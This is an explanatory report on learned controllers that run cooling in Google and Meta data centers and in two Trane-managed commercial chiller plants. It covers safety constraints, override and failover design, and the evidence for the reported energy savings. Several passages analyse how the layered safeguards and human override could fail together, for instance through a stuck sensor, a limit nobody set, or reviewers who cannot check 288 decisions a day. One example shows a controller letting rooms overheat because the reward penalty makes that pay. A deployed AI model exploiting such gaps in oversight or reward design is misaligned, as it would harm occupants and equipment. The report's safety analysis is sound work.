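# What machine-learning control of real buildings and data centers reveals about deployed AI safety

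## How buildings and data centers are cooled and controlled

A learned controller is a program that runs equipment using a model or decision rule fitted to data. Older automation follows only rules that an engineer wrote by hand. Since the mid-2010s, companies and research groups have connected learned controllers to the cooling and heating of working data centers, offices, university campuses and homes, mainly to save energy. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) quotes a figure that space cooling uses about a tenth of the world's electricity. The deployments also matter to AI safety because they put learned software in charge of physical machinery, usually with people in the building and an operator who could switch the software off. Understanding how they performed requires some knowledge of the machinery and the earlier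 controls.

### The path of the heat

Nearly all the electricity a server uses turns into heat. Fans inside the server draw in cool air and blow it out 6 to more than 22 °C hotter. ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, recommends that the incoming air stay between 18 and 27 °C, as Van Geet and Sickinger (2024) explain in *Best Practices Guide for Energy-Efficient Data Center Design*. The hot air goes to an air handler, a cabinet in which a fan blows it across a coil of pipe full of chilled water. The water cools the air and leaves warm. An office air handler removes heat from sunlight, people and lamps in the same way, and it also dries the air and mixes in outside air.

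The warm water then flows to the chiller plant, the group of chillers, cooling towers and pumps that makes cold water for a large building or data center. Inside each chiller, a compressor drives a refrigerant around a closed loop. The refrigerant takes heat from the chilled water as it evaporates at a low temperature, then gives that heat to a second water loop, called the condenser water, as it condenses at a higher temperature. Pumps send the condenser water to a cooling tower outdoors. Fans in the tower blow air through the water, and some of the water evaporates and carries the heat away.

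A cooling tower can cool water only to a little above the wet-bulb temperature, which is what a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth reads in moving air. When that temperature is low enough, the tower can provide all the cooling with the compressors off, which engineers call free cooling. Most homes and smaller buildings have no chiller plant, and their refrigerant heats or cools the air directly. The densest computing racks now draw more than 125 kW each, and operators cool many of them by piping liquid to plates on the chips.

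The compressor uses the most power in a chiller plant. *Optimization of Variable Speed Chiller Plants* (Hail, Hatley and Underhill, 2016) describes a federal courthouse complex in Montgomery, Alabama, with chillers rated at 291 kW and tower fans at 40 kW, a ratio of about seven. The training manual *Chiller-Plant Control* puts the usual ratio at five to ten. A compressor works less when the temperature gap between the chilled water and the condenser water is small, so EPA's *WaterSense at Work* (2012) advises lowering the condenser water temperature. Running the tower fans faster does this and eases the load on the chillers, but the fans then use more power. Fan power rises roughly with the cube of fan speed, so the last few degrees of cooling take a lot of extra power.

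Whether running a fan faster saves power overall depends on how much the chiller gains from colder condenser water. One of the Montgomery fans would draw about 20 kW at 80 percent speed and 40 kW at full speed. Suppose the extra 20 kW makes the water 5 °F (about 3 °C) colder. By a rule of thumb that Hail and colleagues cite, a chiller gains 0.4 percent in efficiency per degree Fahrenheit, so a fully loaded one would save about 6 kW and the plant would use more power overall. FacilitiesNet, a trade publication, gives a gain of 10 to 13 percent per 5 °F for chillers with variable-speed compressors. At that rate, the chiller would save around 30 kW, more than the extra power the fan uses.

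Hand-written rules handle this coarsely. One common rule, given as an example in Energy Code Ace's *NA7.5.16 Condenser Water Temperature Reset Controls Acceptance*, keeps the condenser water a fixed 7 °F above the wet-bulb temperature. The Montgomery plant once kept its condenser water at a constant 80 to 85 °F. Luo and colleagues found that their learned controller set a lower condenser water target, on average, than the fixed one it replaced, and that the plant used less total power when the target was lower.

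Data-center operators usually report efficiency as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the facility's total power divided by the power used by the computing equipment, both measured over a year. A PUE of 1.0 would mean that cooling, lighting and electrical losses used no power. The 2026 average was 1.52 per site, or 1.36 when larger sites are given more weight, according to Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026). Server fans count as computing equipment, and Van Geet and Sickinger note that warming the intake air from 77 to 91 °F can more than double the power they use. A warmer room can therefore improve the PUE by more than it improves the electricity bill, although the cooling plant usually saves far more power than the fans add.

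### The controls already in place

A plant has several layers of control before anyone adds machine learning. The lowest consists of safety interlocks built into the machines, which work regardless of what the layers above them command. A chiller shuts down, or "trips", when its internal pressures leave their safe range, and flow switches keep it from starting until water is moving through both of its loops. Computing equipment also has protections. The Nvidia V100, an older graphics processor, begins to slow itself at a chip temperature of about 85 °C, according to *Coordinated Cooling and Compute Management for AI Datacenters* (2026).

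Local feedback loops come next, each holding a single quantity at a setpoint, a target value such as a water temperature, by opening a valve or speeding up a fan. The sequence of operations sits above the loops and consists of hand-written rules for when equipment turns on and which setpoints it gets. At Montgomery, a call for cooling starts the chilled-water pump. The condenser-water pump starts after a delay, and the chiller starts after a further delay and proof of flow. If that chiller cannot hold the water temperature, a second one starts after 30 minutes and runs for at least two and a half hours. A building management system (BMS), the on-site computer that reads the sensors and commands the equipment, carries out the sequence.

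A supervisory controller chooses setpoints and leaves other controllers to drive the valves, fans and compressors directly. Luo and colleagues' learned controller worked at this supervisory level. Every five minutes, it proposed water temperatures, flows, pressures and the number of machines to run. The BMS checked each proposal and could change it before it reached the equipment.

Several safeguards would therefore have to fail before a bad setpoint could damage a chiller. But many of those safeguards exist to protect the chiller, and a chiller that trips to prevent damage also stops cooling the building. Trips happen under ordinary automation too. In cool weather, when the Montgomery buildings needed little cooling, the chillers switched on and off in quick succession under their old controls and sometimes tripped.

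A learned controller can also be used only for advice. It recommends a setpoint to staff, who decide whether to enter it. Under direct control, the software sends its output to the BMS without a person in between. Google used advisory control in its data centers before moving to direct control. With advisory control, a person checks every change, but changes are slow and infrequent. Direct control can adjust the plant all day, so it has to be checked by software limits and by people who watch the results.

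An override is a human command that replaces or ends the learned controller's action. A fallback controller is the conventional controller, usually the old sequence of operations, that takes over when the learned one fails or someone switches it off. Luo and colleagues made the old sequence the default, so their system gained control only when an operator flipped a switch. Control returned to the sequence automatically if the learned controller broke a constraint by more than a tolerated amount or produced no command. Staff on either side could also disable the learned controller by hand, and an operator then had to flip the switch again before it could resume.

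BACnet, a widely used communication standard for building equipment, settles competing commands by priority. Each commandable point, such as a valve position, has 16 priority slots, and the command in the highest-priority filled slot takes effect. If every slot is empty, the point takes a preset default, as OPC Foundation's *Terms used from BACnet standard* describes. Siemens' *Command Priorities and Priority Arrays* reserves levels 1 and 2 for life safety, level 5 for critical equipment and level 8 for a manual operator, so an operator's command automatically overrides a learned controller that writes at level 10. However, a command stays in its slot until something clears it, so a program that crashes can leave its last setpoint in force and prevent the point from falling back to a lower-priority command or its default. A safe design therefore needs a timer or other watchdog to detect that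 the program has stopped writing.

### Planning and learning

Most of the controllers in the field record use one of two methods. The first, model predictive control (MPC), forecasts with a model, optimizes a plan, carries out the first step and then plans again. For example, if electricity gets more expensive at four o'clock, an office's control program might predict the afternoon's heat at noon, compare possible plans and pick one that cools the building early. It carries out only the first fifteen minutes of that plan before reading the sensors and planning again. A poor forecast does limited damage because the next plan starts from fresh measurements. Engineers can derive the model from physics or fit it to data, but the system is a learned controller only if the model is fitted to data.

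Reinforcement learning (RL) means learning which actions to take from data on past actions and the rewards that followed. An RL program might try several condenser-water setpoints on many similar days, with a reward that is higher when the plant uses less energy, and gradually favor the settings that did best. It can do this without a physical model of the building. *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning* (Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) describes this as RL's appeal where such a model would be costly or impractical. The drawback is that a real building has to run on some poor settings while the program learns.

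Offline RL avoids that by training on recorded data, without trying new actions on the live system. The data might be a year of BMS logs, but a log records only what the old controller did. If the old rule always held the chilled water at 44 °F, a model can't learn from its log what happens at 48. Luo and colleagues had a similar problem. Their hand-written sequence had repeated many of the same actions throughout its records, and the first models often learned to ignore the actions and predict from the sensor readings alone. Their finished system was a hybrid that started with recorded data, retrained every day, and used about 5 percent of its decisions to try promising actions with uncertain outcomes.

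### Limits on commands and limits on readings

Whatever the method, the task has the same general form. In slightly simplified notation, the controller should choose actions that

- minimize the expected total of e₀ + e₁ + … + e_T,
- subject to x ≤ a_t ≤ y at every step t,
- and to c(s_t, …, s_{t+H}) ≤ u.

Here e_t is the energy used in step t, a_t is the commands sent, and s_t is the sensor readings. The function c computes a quantity from the readings over the next H steps, such as the highest one. The second line is an action constraint, a limit on what the controller may command. The third is an observation constraint, a limit on a future sensor reading. The trials that Luo and colleagues ran with the equipment maker Trane had 59 action constraints and 24 observation constraints.

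"The setpoint of chiller 1 may not exceed 42 °F" is an action constraint. Software can discard any proposed setpoint above 42 before it reaches the plant. This check depends on nothing outside the computer, so the designers can guarantee its result. The guarantee covers only the command, and the controller will enforce the limit even if 42 is the wrong number.

A rule that the supply water may not exceed 45 °F at any time in the next fifteen minutes is an observation constraint. The controller can only predict whether it will hold, because that depends on the weather, how many people enter the building, how the machines respond and the effects of earlier commands. Luo and colleagues trained ten neural networks, averaged their predictions and added a margin equal to the spread among them. If the average were 44.6 °F and the spread 0.6 °F, the total of 45.2 °F would rule the action out. The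 margin is sensible because networks tend to disagree most about unfamiliar situations. But ten networks trained on the same faulty sensor can also agree on the same wrong answer, and Luo and colleagues promise compliance only if the prediction model is correct. Su, Wu and colleagues (2024) write in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* that in electricity grids, too, bounding the actions is easy and keeping the next state of the system safe is the main difficulty.

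The designer must also choose how strictly to enforce a limit. A hard limit removes forbidden options, while a penalty leaves them available but reduces the reward for choosing them. Suppose the penalty is equivalent to using 5 kWh for every hour that a room is one degree too warm. If an hour of extra warmth saves 8 kWh, the best policy under that reward is to let the room get too warm, and a controller that does so is correctly following the reward it was given. A much larger penalty makes such trade-offs rare, but it can also push the controller to overcool, and it still cannot prevent a violation that the model failed to predict.

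Penalties do suit goals that are a matter of degree, such as comfort. A room half a degree over its limit for ten minutes harms nobody. The facilities that Luo and colleagues worked with could accept small violations of the observation constraints, but the team found it very hard to get anyone to say how large the penalty for a violation should be, so they filtered out actions with predicted violations instead. Su and colleagues class penalties as methods that encourage compliance without guaranteeing it. They add that even methods with a mathematical guarantee can fail in a real deployment, where the system differs from the model behind the proof. An observation constraint is therefore "hard" only in how the optimizer treats it, and the water may still get too warm.

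### What can go wrong, and how fast

Server overheating is the quickest harm. Mission Critical's *Maintaining Cooling in a Hot Crisis* cites an Opengate Data Systems study, which found that a typical data center with 5 kW in each cabinet reaches thermal shutdown within three minutes of a power outage, and one with 10 kW per cabinet in less than a minute. Restarting the cooling can take longer. In an example timeline from Engineered Systems' *The Heat Is On but the CRACs Are Off*, full capacity returns after eight and a half minutes. Liquid-cooled halls leave even less time, and Cundall's *Why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling* warns that the returning water can get so hot that the chillers are hard to restart.

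Some efficiency measures also shorten the time available. Schneider Electric lists warmer supply air and closely sized cooling equipment among the trends that can speed up the temperature rise. A supervisory controller that acts every five minutes cannot respond in time if a hall overheats in one minute, so the hall has to rely on backup power, stored cold water and the machines' own protections. However, these figures are for a total loss of cooling. If a setpoint is a few degrees too high, the cooling keeps running, and the first effects are likely to be faster server fans and perhaps slower chips.

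Equipment wear builds up over months or years, though the behavior that causes it can show within a day. The usual worry is frequent starts. Hail and colleagues report that staff at a courthouse in St. Louis saw chillers cycling often under a commercial optimizer, which was then taken out of use for fear of damage. Luo and colleagues allowed a chiller to turn on and off no more than once every two hours. That rule is easy to check in software, but it makes prediction harder because, before shutting a chiller down, the controller has to determine that the remaining ones will suffice for the next two hours.

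Occupied rooms usually become uncomfortable more slowly than servers overheat, because walls and furniture store heat. The temperature drifts out of the comfortable range over tens of minutes or hours, and the occupants notice and complain. Stale air is harder to notice. In a well-mixed room where ventilation replaces the air once an hour, pollutants take an hour or more to approach their new level after a change, and people may not sense it at all. Thermometers don't detect stale air either, so a controller that saves energy by cutting fresh air can harm occupants unnoticed unless someone has installed an air-quality sensor and set a limit on its readings.

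Wasted energy is the mildest of the harms and perhaps the easiest to miss. A controller can use 10 percent more electricity than it should without setting off an alarm or drawing complaints. Detecting the loss requires careful measurement of a baseline, the control method used for comparison. At Montgomery, nobody had recorded the plant's performance before the new optimizer was installed, so Hail and colleagues had to imitate the old controls for about four weeks. Their estimate of the savings ranged from 24 to 47 percent.

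## What Google and Meta report about their own data centers

Google had far more measurements to work with than the staff of the Montgomery courthouse. The Google engineer Jim Gao wrote in *Machine Learning Applications for Data Center Optimization* (2014) that a typical large data center produces millions of readings a day from thousands of sensors, and that operators rarely used them for anything but monitoring. Kava's *Better data centers through machine learning* (2014) says Gao's attempt to do more with them began as a "20 percent project", Google's name for work outside an employee's official job. Within about four years, Google went from predicting the efficiency of its cooling to letting software run the cooling.

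### From prediction to advice

Gao trained a neural network, a program that fits a flexible formula to examples, to predict a data center's PUE. Its 19 inputs included the server load, the weather, several setpoints and the number of chillers and cooling towers running. The data covered about two years at five-minute intervals. On readings held back for testing, the average error was 0.004. At a PUE of 1.1, that is 0.4 percent of the total, but 4 percent of the 0.1 that cooling and other overhead add.

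The test was also fairly easy. Gao shuffled the readings before setting aside 30 percent for testing, so about nine in ten test readings had a training reading taken five minutes earlier or later. A network can do well on such a test by matching test readings to nearly identical training readings. Errors grew at PUE values above 1.14, where Gao had few examples. These errors matter for control because a program searching for better settings needs predictions about conditions the plant has rarely been in.

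At first, Google's staff used the model's predictions only to inform their own decisions. The model predicted that raising the water temperature by 3 °F would lower the PUE by about 0.005. Staff tried this for three weeks, and the PUE was lower by about that much than in earlier periods with similar load and weather, though only while the chillers were off. Local teams also noticed that the measured PUE was 0.02 to 0.1 higher than predicted, and found natural-gas meters that were reporting in the wrong units. A bad prediction could do little harm at this stage because nothing changed until a person acted on it.

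By 2016, Google was working with DeepMind, the AI company it had bought in 2014, on a system that recommended settings. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes one group of neural networks that predicted the average future PUE. Two more groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so the system could avoid recommending actions that would break an operating limit.

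The DeepMind patent *Optimizing Data Center Controls Using Neural Networks* (Evans, Gao and colleagues, 2020) describes one way to search for control settings. The program divides each control's range into steps, such as valve positions of 0, 0.05, 0.1 and so on, and lists every combination. It discards combinations that it predicts will break a limit. Several networks (ten in the patent's example), each trained on a different sample of the data, then predict the PUE for each remaining combination. The program adds a penalty to combinations on which the networks disagree.

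Suppose the networks predict an average PUE of 1.100 with a spread of 0.010 for one combination, and 1.104 with a spread of 0.002 for another. If the penalty equals the spread, the scores are 1.110 and 1.106, and the program picks the second combination, whose PUE it can predict more reliably. The patent also includes an exploration mode that subtracts the spread instead. The scores are then 1.090 and 1.102, and the program picks the first, more uncertain combination to learn from it.

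Evans and Gao tested the recommendations at one live data center and report that they consistently cut cooling energy by 40 percent. Their published evidence is a graph of one "typical day of testing", on which the PUE dropped when staff turned the recommendations on and rose again when they turned them off. Turning the recommendations on and off at one site gives better evidence than comparing two years, because the building and equipment stay the same. But one selected day is weak evidence of performance over a year.

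The saving was also much smaller as a share of the whole site's electricity. Evans and Gao equate it to a 15 percent reduction in PUE overhead. At Google's 2013 average PUE of 1.12, that would lower the PUE to about 1.10 and save about 1.6 percent of the site's total electricity. *Google's AI cuts data centre power consumption* (Avenant, 2016) reported the saving as 15 percent of the data centers' overall energy, which would be more than the entire overhead at a PUE of 1.12.

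### Why operators asked for direct control

Operators found the advice useful, but they told DeepMind that carrying it out took too much effort and supervision. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that they asked whether they could get similar savings without doing it by hand. They had also learned from the system to spread the cooling load across more machines. Two tower fans at half speed, for example, move about as much air as one at full speed but use roughly a quarter of the power.

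The people who had been checking each action therefore asked for automation themselves, because the checking was a burden. Joe Kava, Google's vice president for data centers, said that managers trusted the earlier system and had few concerns about giving it more control, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). Managers had some basis for that trust, since they had seen about two years of recommendations. But Kava was the executive in charge, and Google did not publish how often operators had rejected the recommendations. That figure would have been useful because each rejected recommendation was an action that an automatic system might have taken.

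By August 2018, the software was directly controlling the cooling at several Google data centers. Every five minutes, a program in Google's cloud collects readings from thousands of sensors and predicts how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature. It picks the combination with the lowest predicted energy use among those that satisfy its safety constraints, then sends it to the data center. The local control system checks the commands against its own constraints before carrying them out.

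### The eight safety mechanisms

Gamble and Gao list eight mechanisms for keeping the system safe, most of them in a single line. Each addresses a different failure.

| Mechanism | Failure it addresses | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimation | The model knows too little about a proposed action | A confident prediction that is wrong |
| Two-layer verification | The cloud program sends a command outside the limits | A harmful command that no limit forbids |
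| Continuous monitoring | An allowed command turns out badly | A problem that the sensors do not register |
| Automatic failover to a neutral state | A violation continues because nobody steps in | A violation that the monitoring misses |
| Smooth transfer during failover | A sudden change of settings upsets the equipment | A fault that needs an abrupt change |
| Constant communication between cloud and site | The program or network fails and leaves an old command in force | Bad commands sent over a working connection |
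| Rules and heuristics as backup | The plant needs a controller when the AI is off | Conditions that the old rules handle badly |
| Human override | The automatic protections fail | A problem that staff notice too late |

Gao, Gamble and colleagues' *Integrating Machine Learning into Control Systems for Industrial Facilities* (2022), a Google patent application dating back to 2017, describes in more detail how a local controller could do this. The controller compares each proposed setting with an allowed range. If the limit is ten cooling towers and ten are running, it rejects a proposal to start another. It can also reject proposals that have been changing too fast or too erratically, and it can block AI control when a sensor reading is out of range. In these cases, it can hold the last known good settings while the old rules take over. A regular "heartbeat" signal shows that the cloud program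 is still connected. If the signal stops for too long, the controller returns to the old rules, which would prevent a crashed program from leaving its last setpoint in force. The application shows what Google's engineers designed, but it does not establish which of these checks ran in the data centers.

Several of the eight mechanisms can fail together. The two layers of verification run in different places, so a bug in the cloud program or a corrupted command should not get past both. They offer less protection against a limit that people forgot to set. Operators defined the cloud program's limits, and the local system has its own list, but if neither includes a minimum temperature for the tower water, a command for near-freezing water would pass both checks. Monitoring and automatic failover would not react either, because they respond to violations of the limits people have written.

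A faulty sensor can defeat a different set of protections. Suppose a sensor sticks at 70 °F while the air around it warms to 85 °F. The networks base their predictions on the false reading, the monitoring compares it with the limit, and the operator sees it on the screen. A range check would catch a reading of 200 °F but accept 70 °F. Other sensors nearby may register the heat, and comparing measurements with predictions can also help, as it did with the gas meters.

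Failover, smooth transfer and human override all return the plant to the same on-site rules. Those rules had a long record at Google before Google introduced the AI, which makes them a good fallback. But staff have to keep them up to date as the equipment changes, and the rules may take over when the plant is in a state they would never have put it in. Google has not published how often these handovers happened or how well they went.

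Human override depends on someone noticing the problem. A five-minute cycle allows 288 decisions a day, far too many for a person to review carefully. MIT Technology Review reported that a manager could watch the system and see its confidence in its proposed changes. That helps when the system is uncertain, but the display could falsely reassure the manager when the system is confident and wrong.

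### Savings, limits and colder water

Gamble and Gao report that direct control improved efficiency by 12 percent at launch and by about 30 percent nine months later. They measured efficiency as the power used per unit of cooling and compared it with a baseline from before AI control. The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey told MIT Technology Review that cooling uses about 10 percent of a data center's energy, so a 30 percent cut would save about 3 percent of the total.

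Learning may not explain all of the rise from 12 to 30 percent. Gamble and Gao attribute the rise to more training data, which grew from about 12 million to more than 80 million examples over the same period. But the data would have grown whether or not it helped, and the weather, equipment and software could also have changed. Their graph also plots a trailing twelve-month figure over less than a year of operation. If the twelve months included some from before direct control, the figure would have improved as those months dropped out, even if the controller had learned nothing. Gamble and Gao do not explain how they handled this.

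Google also deliberately kept the controller within a narrow operating range. Gamble and Gao acknowledge that this gave up some savings for safety and reliability, and they planned to widen the range as the technology matured. The 40 percent figure from 2016 came from switching recommendations on and off at one site, while the 30 percent figure is an average over several sites against a historical baseline. The difference between them therefore doesn't measure the savings given up for safety, though SiliconANGLE (2018) compared the two figures directly.

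It is also unclear whether operators were already following the AI's advice during the baseline period. If the advice had cut cooling energy by 40 percent, cutting the remainder by 30 percent would bring the total saving to 58 percent. The restricted system's saving would then be 18 points higher than the old one's instead of 10 points lower.

Engineers need to compare the same plant with and without a constraint to find how much the constraint reduces energy savings. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (Jadhav and Liu, 2026) makes this comparison in a simulation of the cooling system at Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. The best settings saved 30.1 percent of the energy without a limit on how quickly the equipment could change and 27.8 percent with one, a difference of 2.3 percentage points. The result covers one type of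 limit in one simulated plant, so it can't be used to estimate how much Google's constraints reduced its savings.

Even within its narrow range, Google's controller surprised the staff. Dan Fuenffinger, a data center operator, called it "amazing" that the system learned to use winter weather to make colder water than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. He is also named as an inventor on Google's patent application, so he had a stake in the system. Gao's 2014 model had favored warmer water from the towers because the fans there then do less work. Both findings can be right, because the balance between fan power and savings elsewhere in the plant changes with the weather.

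The new behavior was useful, but staff who did not expect it may not have considered it when they set the limits. Cooling towers can also ice up in winter. According to Gao's 2014 paper, Google switched to drycoolers, which are less efficient, when the risk of icing was high. A controller that makes the water colder in winter increases that risk, so it needs a suitable lower limit or an operator who recognizes the danger. Gamble and Gao do not report any icing.

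### Meta's simulator

Meta's learned controller has a much narrower role, setting only how much air fans supply to the servers, according to Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024). Most of Meta's existing data centers cool their servers with outside air, which passes through filters and a misting chamber before the fans push it down to the server floor. The building management system keeps this air between 65 and 85 °F and between 13 and 80 percent relative humidity.

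Restricting the controller to one setpoint rules out many mistakes without relying on any prediction. But if the fans supply too little air, hot exhaust can still leak back to the server intakes, even when the incoming air is cool enough. Meta's engineers therefore want to limit the temperature rise in the cold aisle, where the servers draw in air, or keep the air pressure there higher than on the exhaust side.

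Meta trained the controller with RL in a simulator because learning on a live site could have overheated the servers or disrupted service. The training program starts from a real recorded state, tries different airflows in the simulator and keeps the ones with the best results. It uses these as examples to improve its policy, the rule that picks an airflow for each state. Unlike a log from the old controller, the simulator can also predict what would happen under settings and weather that the site has never experienced. The controller's reliability in those conditions depends on how accurate the simulator's predictions are.

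Meta (2022) tested the simulator on a severe winter storm in Texas in February 2021, when the outside temperature fell to −2 °F. Over 15 days, its predictions of the supply air temperature were off by 0.5 °F on average. On 24 random dates in 2021, the average error was 1.3 °F. These are good results, and the storm was a demanding test because the simulator received only the outside air conditions, the server load and two setpoints. The random dates covered a wide range of conditions, but the storm didn't test the simulator in hot weather, when servers have the least margin. Both error figures are for the air entering the hall. The main risk of reducing airflow is that temperatures rise closer to the servers, and Meta gives no error figure for temperatures there.

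Meta has run the controller at one of its data center regions since 2021 and reports average savings of 20 percent in supply-fan energy and 4 percent in water. Fan power rises with the cube of airflow, so supplying about 7 percent less air would be enough to save 20 percent. Meta also reports that temperatures never went outside their limits, and it published a graph of them. It does not explain how it adjusted the savings for differences in weather and server load. The 20 percent covers only the supply fans, so it isn't comparable with Google's 30 percent.

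In 2024, Meta was extending the system to its other existing data centers and planned to use the same method when designing new data centers for AI. With a simulator, Meta can use the method before a new building has any operating records, but engineers then have no site measurements to check the simulator against. Neither of Meta's articles describes a fallback controller or a way for staff to override the AI. Such protections may well exist, since the BMS still runs the other controls and Meta could plot its original airflow setpoint beside the new one.

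### What the companies have left unpublished

These accounts are good evidence that Google and Meta put learned controllers in charge of real cooling equipment and thought the results worth expanding. Both companies would bear the cost of an outage, so they had strong reasons to check that the systems were safe enough for their own use. But they chose which results to publish. Neither has released an incident log or a count of overrides and automatic failovers, so outsiders cannot calculate a failure rate. A low number of overrides could mean either that the controller performed well or that staff had stopped watching closely.

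Google promised more detail in 2016, when Evans and Gao wrote that an upcoming publication would explain how they built the system. In 2018, Electronics Cooling's *DCIM and DeepMind Take 2* noted that much of the data was still unpublished. Jadhav and Liu write that the 40 percent claim drew criticism for its lack of peer review and reproducibility. The patents have since disclosed much of the design but contain no operating results. Google reports an average PUE of 1.09 across its data centers in 2025, compared with 1.12 in 2013. That is a quarter less overhead, but new buildings and equipment could account for much of the reduction, and the figure does not isolate the effect of AI.

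Sources disagree about whether the 2018 system used reinforcement learning (RL). MIT Technology Review described it that way, and Su and colleagues list it among real-world uses of RL. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, declines to count it without a public primary source showing that the controller used RL rather than predictive control. DeepMind's patent supports both readings. It describes networks that learn to predict PUE from past examples, which is ordinary supervised learning, but it also mentions a "reinforcement learning loop".

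For safety, it matters more whether the controller tried uncertain actions on a working data center to learn from them. The patent includes a mode for doing so, but Gamble and Gao write that the 2018 system eliminated actions in which it had low confidence, which suggests that it did little or no deliberate exploration.

Later papers give much fuller accounts, but of other systems. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic and colleagues, 2018) describes a separate experiment on a Google server floor. Luo and colleagues published the method, constraints and live test results for two commercial cooling plants that Google and DeepMind controlled in collaboration with Trane.

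## Live trials by Google and Trane in two commercial cooling plants

Luo and colleagues published much of what is missing from Google's accounts of its own data centers, including the algorithm's settings, the faults engineers found and the rules for switching the system off. They worked with Trane, which supplied the building management systems, to test their controller, BCOOLER, on two chiller plants. One plant cooled several buildings on a university campus, and the other cooled a building with a shopping center, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

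BCOOLER grew out of the algorithm in Google's data centers, but its task was harder. Servers give off fairly steady heat, whereas the heat in a commercial building rises and falls as people come and go. BCOOLER also had to coordinate several chillers, which added many more limits. At least one of the plants could switch to free cooling in cold weather, and in that mode some of the usual commands have no effect and different limits apply.

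### Alternating days

In each three-month trial, BCOOLER and Trane's sequence of operations controlled the plant on alternate days. Because a week has an odd number of days, each controller got every day of the week in turn. The team discarded the first two hours after each handover, when the plant could still be responding to the previous controller. They sorted the remaining hours into groups with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load and compared the two controllers within each group. Then they averaged the differences, giving more weight to groups with more hours.

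Alternating the controllers daily is a much stronger design than comparing energy use before and after an upgrade. Before-and-after comparisons are often unreliable because a building can change for unrelated reasons in the meantime, according to the University of California, Berkeley study *Demonstrating the reliability of randomized measurement and verification for switchable control retrofits*. With daily alternation, a new tenant or a worn pump affects both controllers. One day's control may still have affected the next day's results. If BCOOLER left the walls and furniture slightly warmer at the end of its day, the old sequence would have had extra heat to remove, possibly for more than two hours.

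With BCOOLER, the chiller plants used about 9 percent less energy than with the old control sequence on the campus and 13 percent less at the mixed-use building. These figures exclude the buildings' other energy use. The team had tuned the old sequence while preparing the sites for AI, so the baseline was better than usual. Luo and colleagues infer that BCOOLER would save more in an average plant. That is probably right, but part of the larger saving would come from correcting poor tuning, which an engineer can do without machine learning.

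BCOOLER saved the most when the air was cool and the load was low. On hot days with a high load, the machines ran near full capacity, which left the controller few options. One trial ran from July 19 to November 1, 2021, with a pause in August. The range of weather in that period gave the team more confidence that the system would work all year, but a trial that ends in the fall can also make the annual saving look larger than it would be.

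Weighting the average by hours could have a similar effect. Suppose a plant draws 200 kW for half of its hours, when the controller saves 20 percent, and 800 kW for the other half, when it saves 5 percent. The average saving weighted by hours is 12.5 percent. But the controller saves 40 kW in both conditions, which is 8 percent of the plant's average draw of 500 kW. Luo and colleagues weighted by hours, and their chart gives each group's saving as a percentage, so their overall figures may be higher than the share of energy the plants saved.

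Savings also grew as the trial went on. Luo and colleagues offer three possible reasons: the networks had more data, engineers fixed software faults along the way, and fall weather left more room to optimize. The 9 and 13 percent savings therefore come from a system that engineers were still repairing. Luo and colleagues could not separate the three effects. To measure the benefit of any one change, they would have had to run two versions of BCOOLER side by side through a range of weather, and the trials were too short for that.

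In the trial for which the team published a breakdown, BCOOLER kept most readings within their limits about as often as the old sequence. Luo and colleagues conclude that occupants were as comfortable as before. They judge comfort by the limits the building managers had set and report no occupant survey or complaint count. Rawat accepts the trials as evidence for reinforcement learning in commercial cooling but notes that they were two field experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout.

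### From 100,000 candidates to one command

BCOOLER had about a minute in each five-minute cycle to choose up to 12 settings, such as the water temperature of each chiller, the number of cooling towers and the flow of condenser water. Even four values per setting would give about ten million combinations. BCOOLER built the combinations one setting at a time and dropped any partial combination that broke an action constraint, which left about 100,000 candidates. Most were close to the current settings, for fine adjustment, and a few were further away.

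Ten neural networks then evaluated every candidate. Each network used 50 sensor readings and the 12 proposed settings to predict the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes and the highest or lowest value that each of 24 readings would reach. As a safety margin, the program added the standard deviation of the networks' predictions to each average predicted peak and removed candidates whose total exceeded the limit. For lower limits, it subtracted the standard deviation from the average predicted minimum and removed candidates whose result fell below the limit.

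The following numbers are invented to illustrate the choice. The supply water has a limit of 45 °F, and three candidates remain.

| Candidate | Predicted peak | Spread | Total | Predicted power | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44.2 °F | 0.5 | 44.7 °F | 500 kW | 10 |
| B | 44.6 °F | 0.7 | 45.3 °F | 480 kW | 10 |
| C | 43.9 °F | 0.8 | 44.7 °F | 505 kW | 30 |

Candidate B would use the least power, but the program removes it because 45.3 is over the limit. It scores the other two much as DeepMind's patent describes. In an ordinary decision, it adds the spread, which gives 510 kW for A and 535 kW for C, and picks A. When it explores, about 14 times a day, it subtracts the spread, which gives 490 kW for A and 475 kW for C, and chooses between them at random, with C more likely.

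When the program explores, it therefore favors candidates whose power is uncertain, but only among those that have passed the limits. A candidate whose temperature is uncertain is less likely to pass. This is a sensible way to experiment on a working plant, but the program probably learns less because settings that the plant has rarely used tend to have uncertain temperatures too, and it may remove many of them before trying them.

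The safety margin is fairly small. If the spread matched the true size of the networks' errors, and the errors followed a bell curve, a candidate whose total was exactly 45 °F would break the limit about one time in six. Warmer chilled water usually saves power, so the search tends to favor candidates with totals near 45 °F. The two facilities could tolerate small violations, so this margin is easier to accept there than for a limit that protects people or equipment from immediate harm.

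The spread can also be much smaller than the true error. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, tested ten networks on a curve that was hard to learn in one region. The networks all made a similar mistake there, so their predictions were close together and the estimated uncertainty was low. When the researchers trained networks on 20 different samples of data, the predictions varied more than those of ten networks trained on a single sample. The usual method of training on a single sample had therefore missed some of the uncertainty, even where the networks did not share a mistake.

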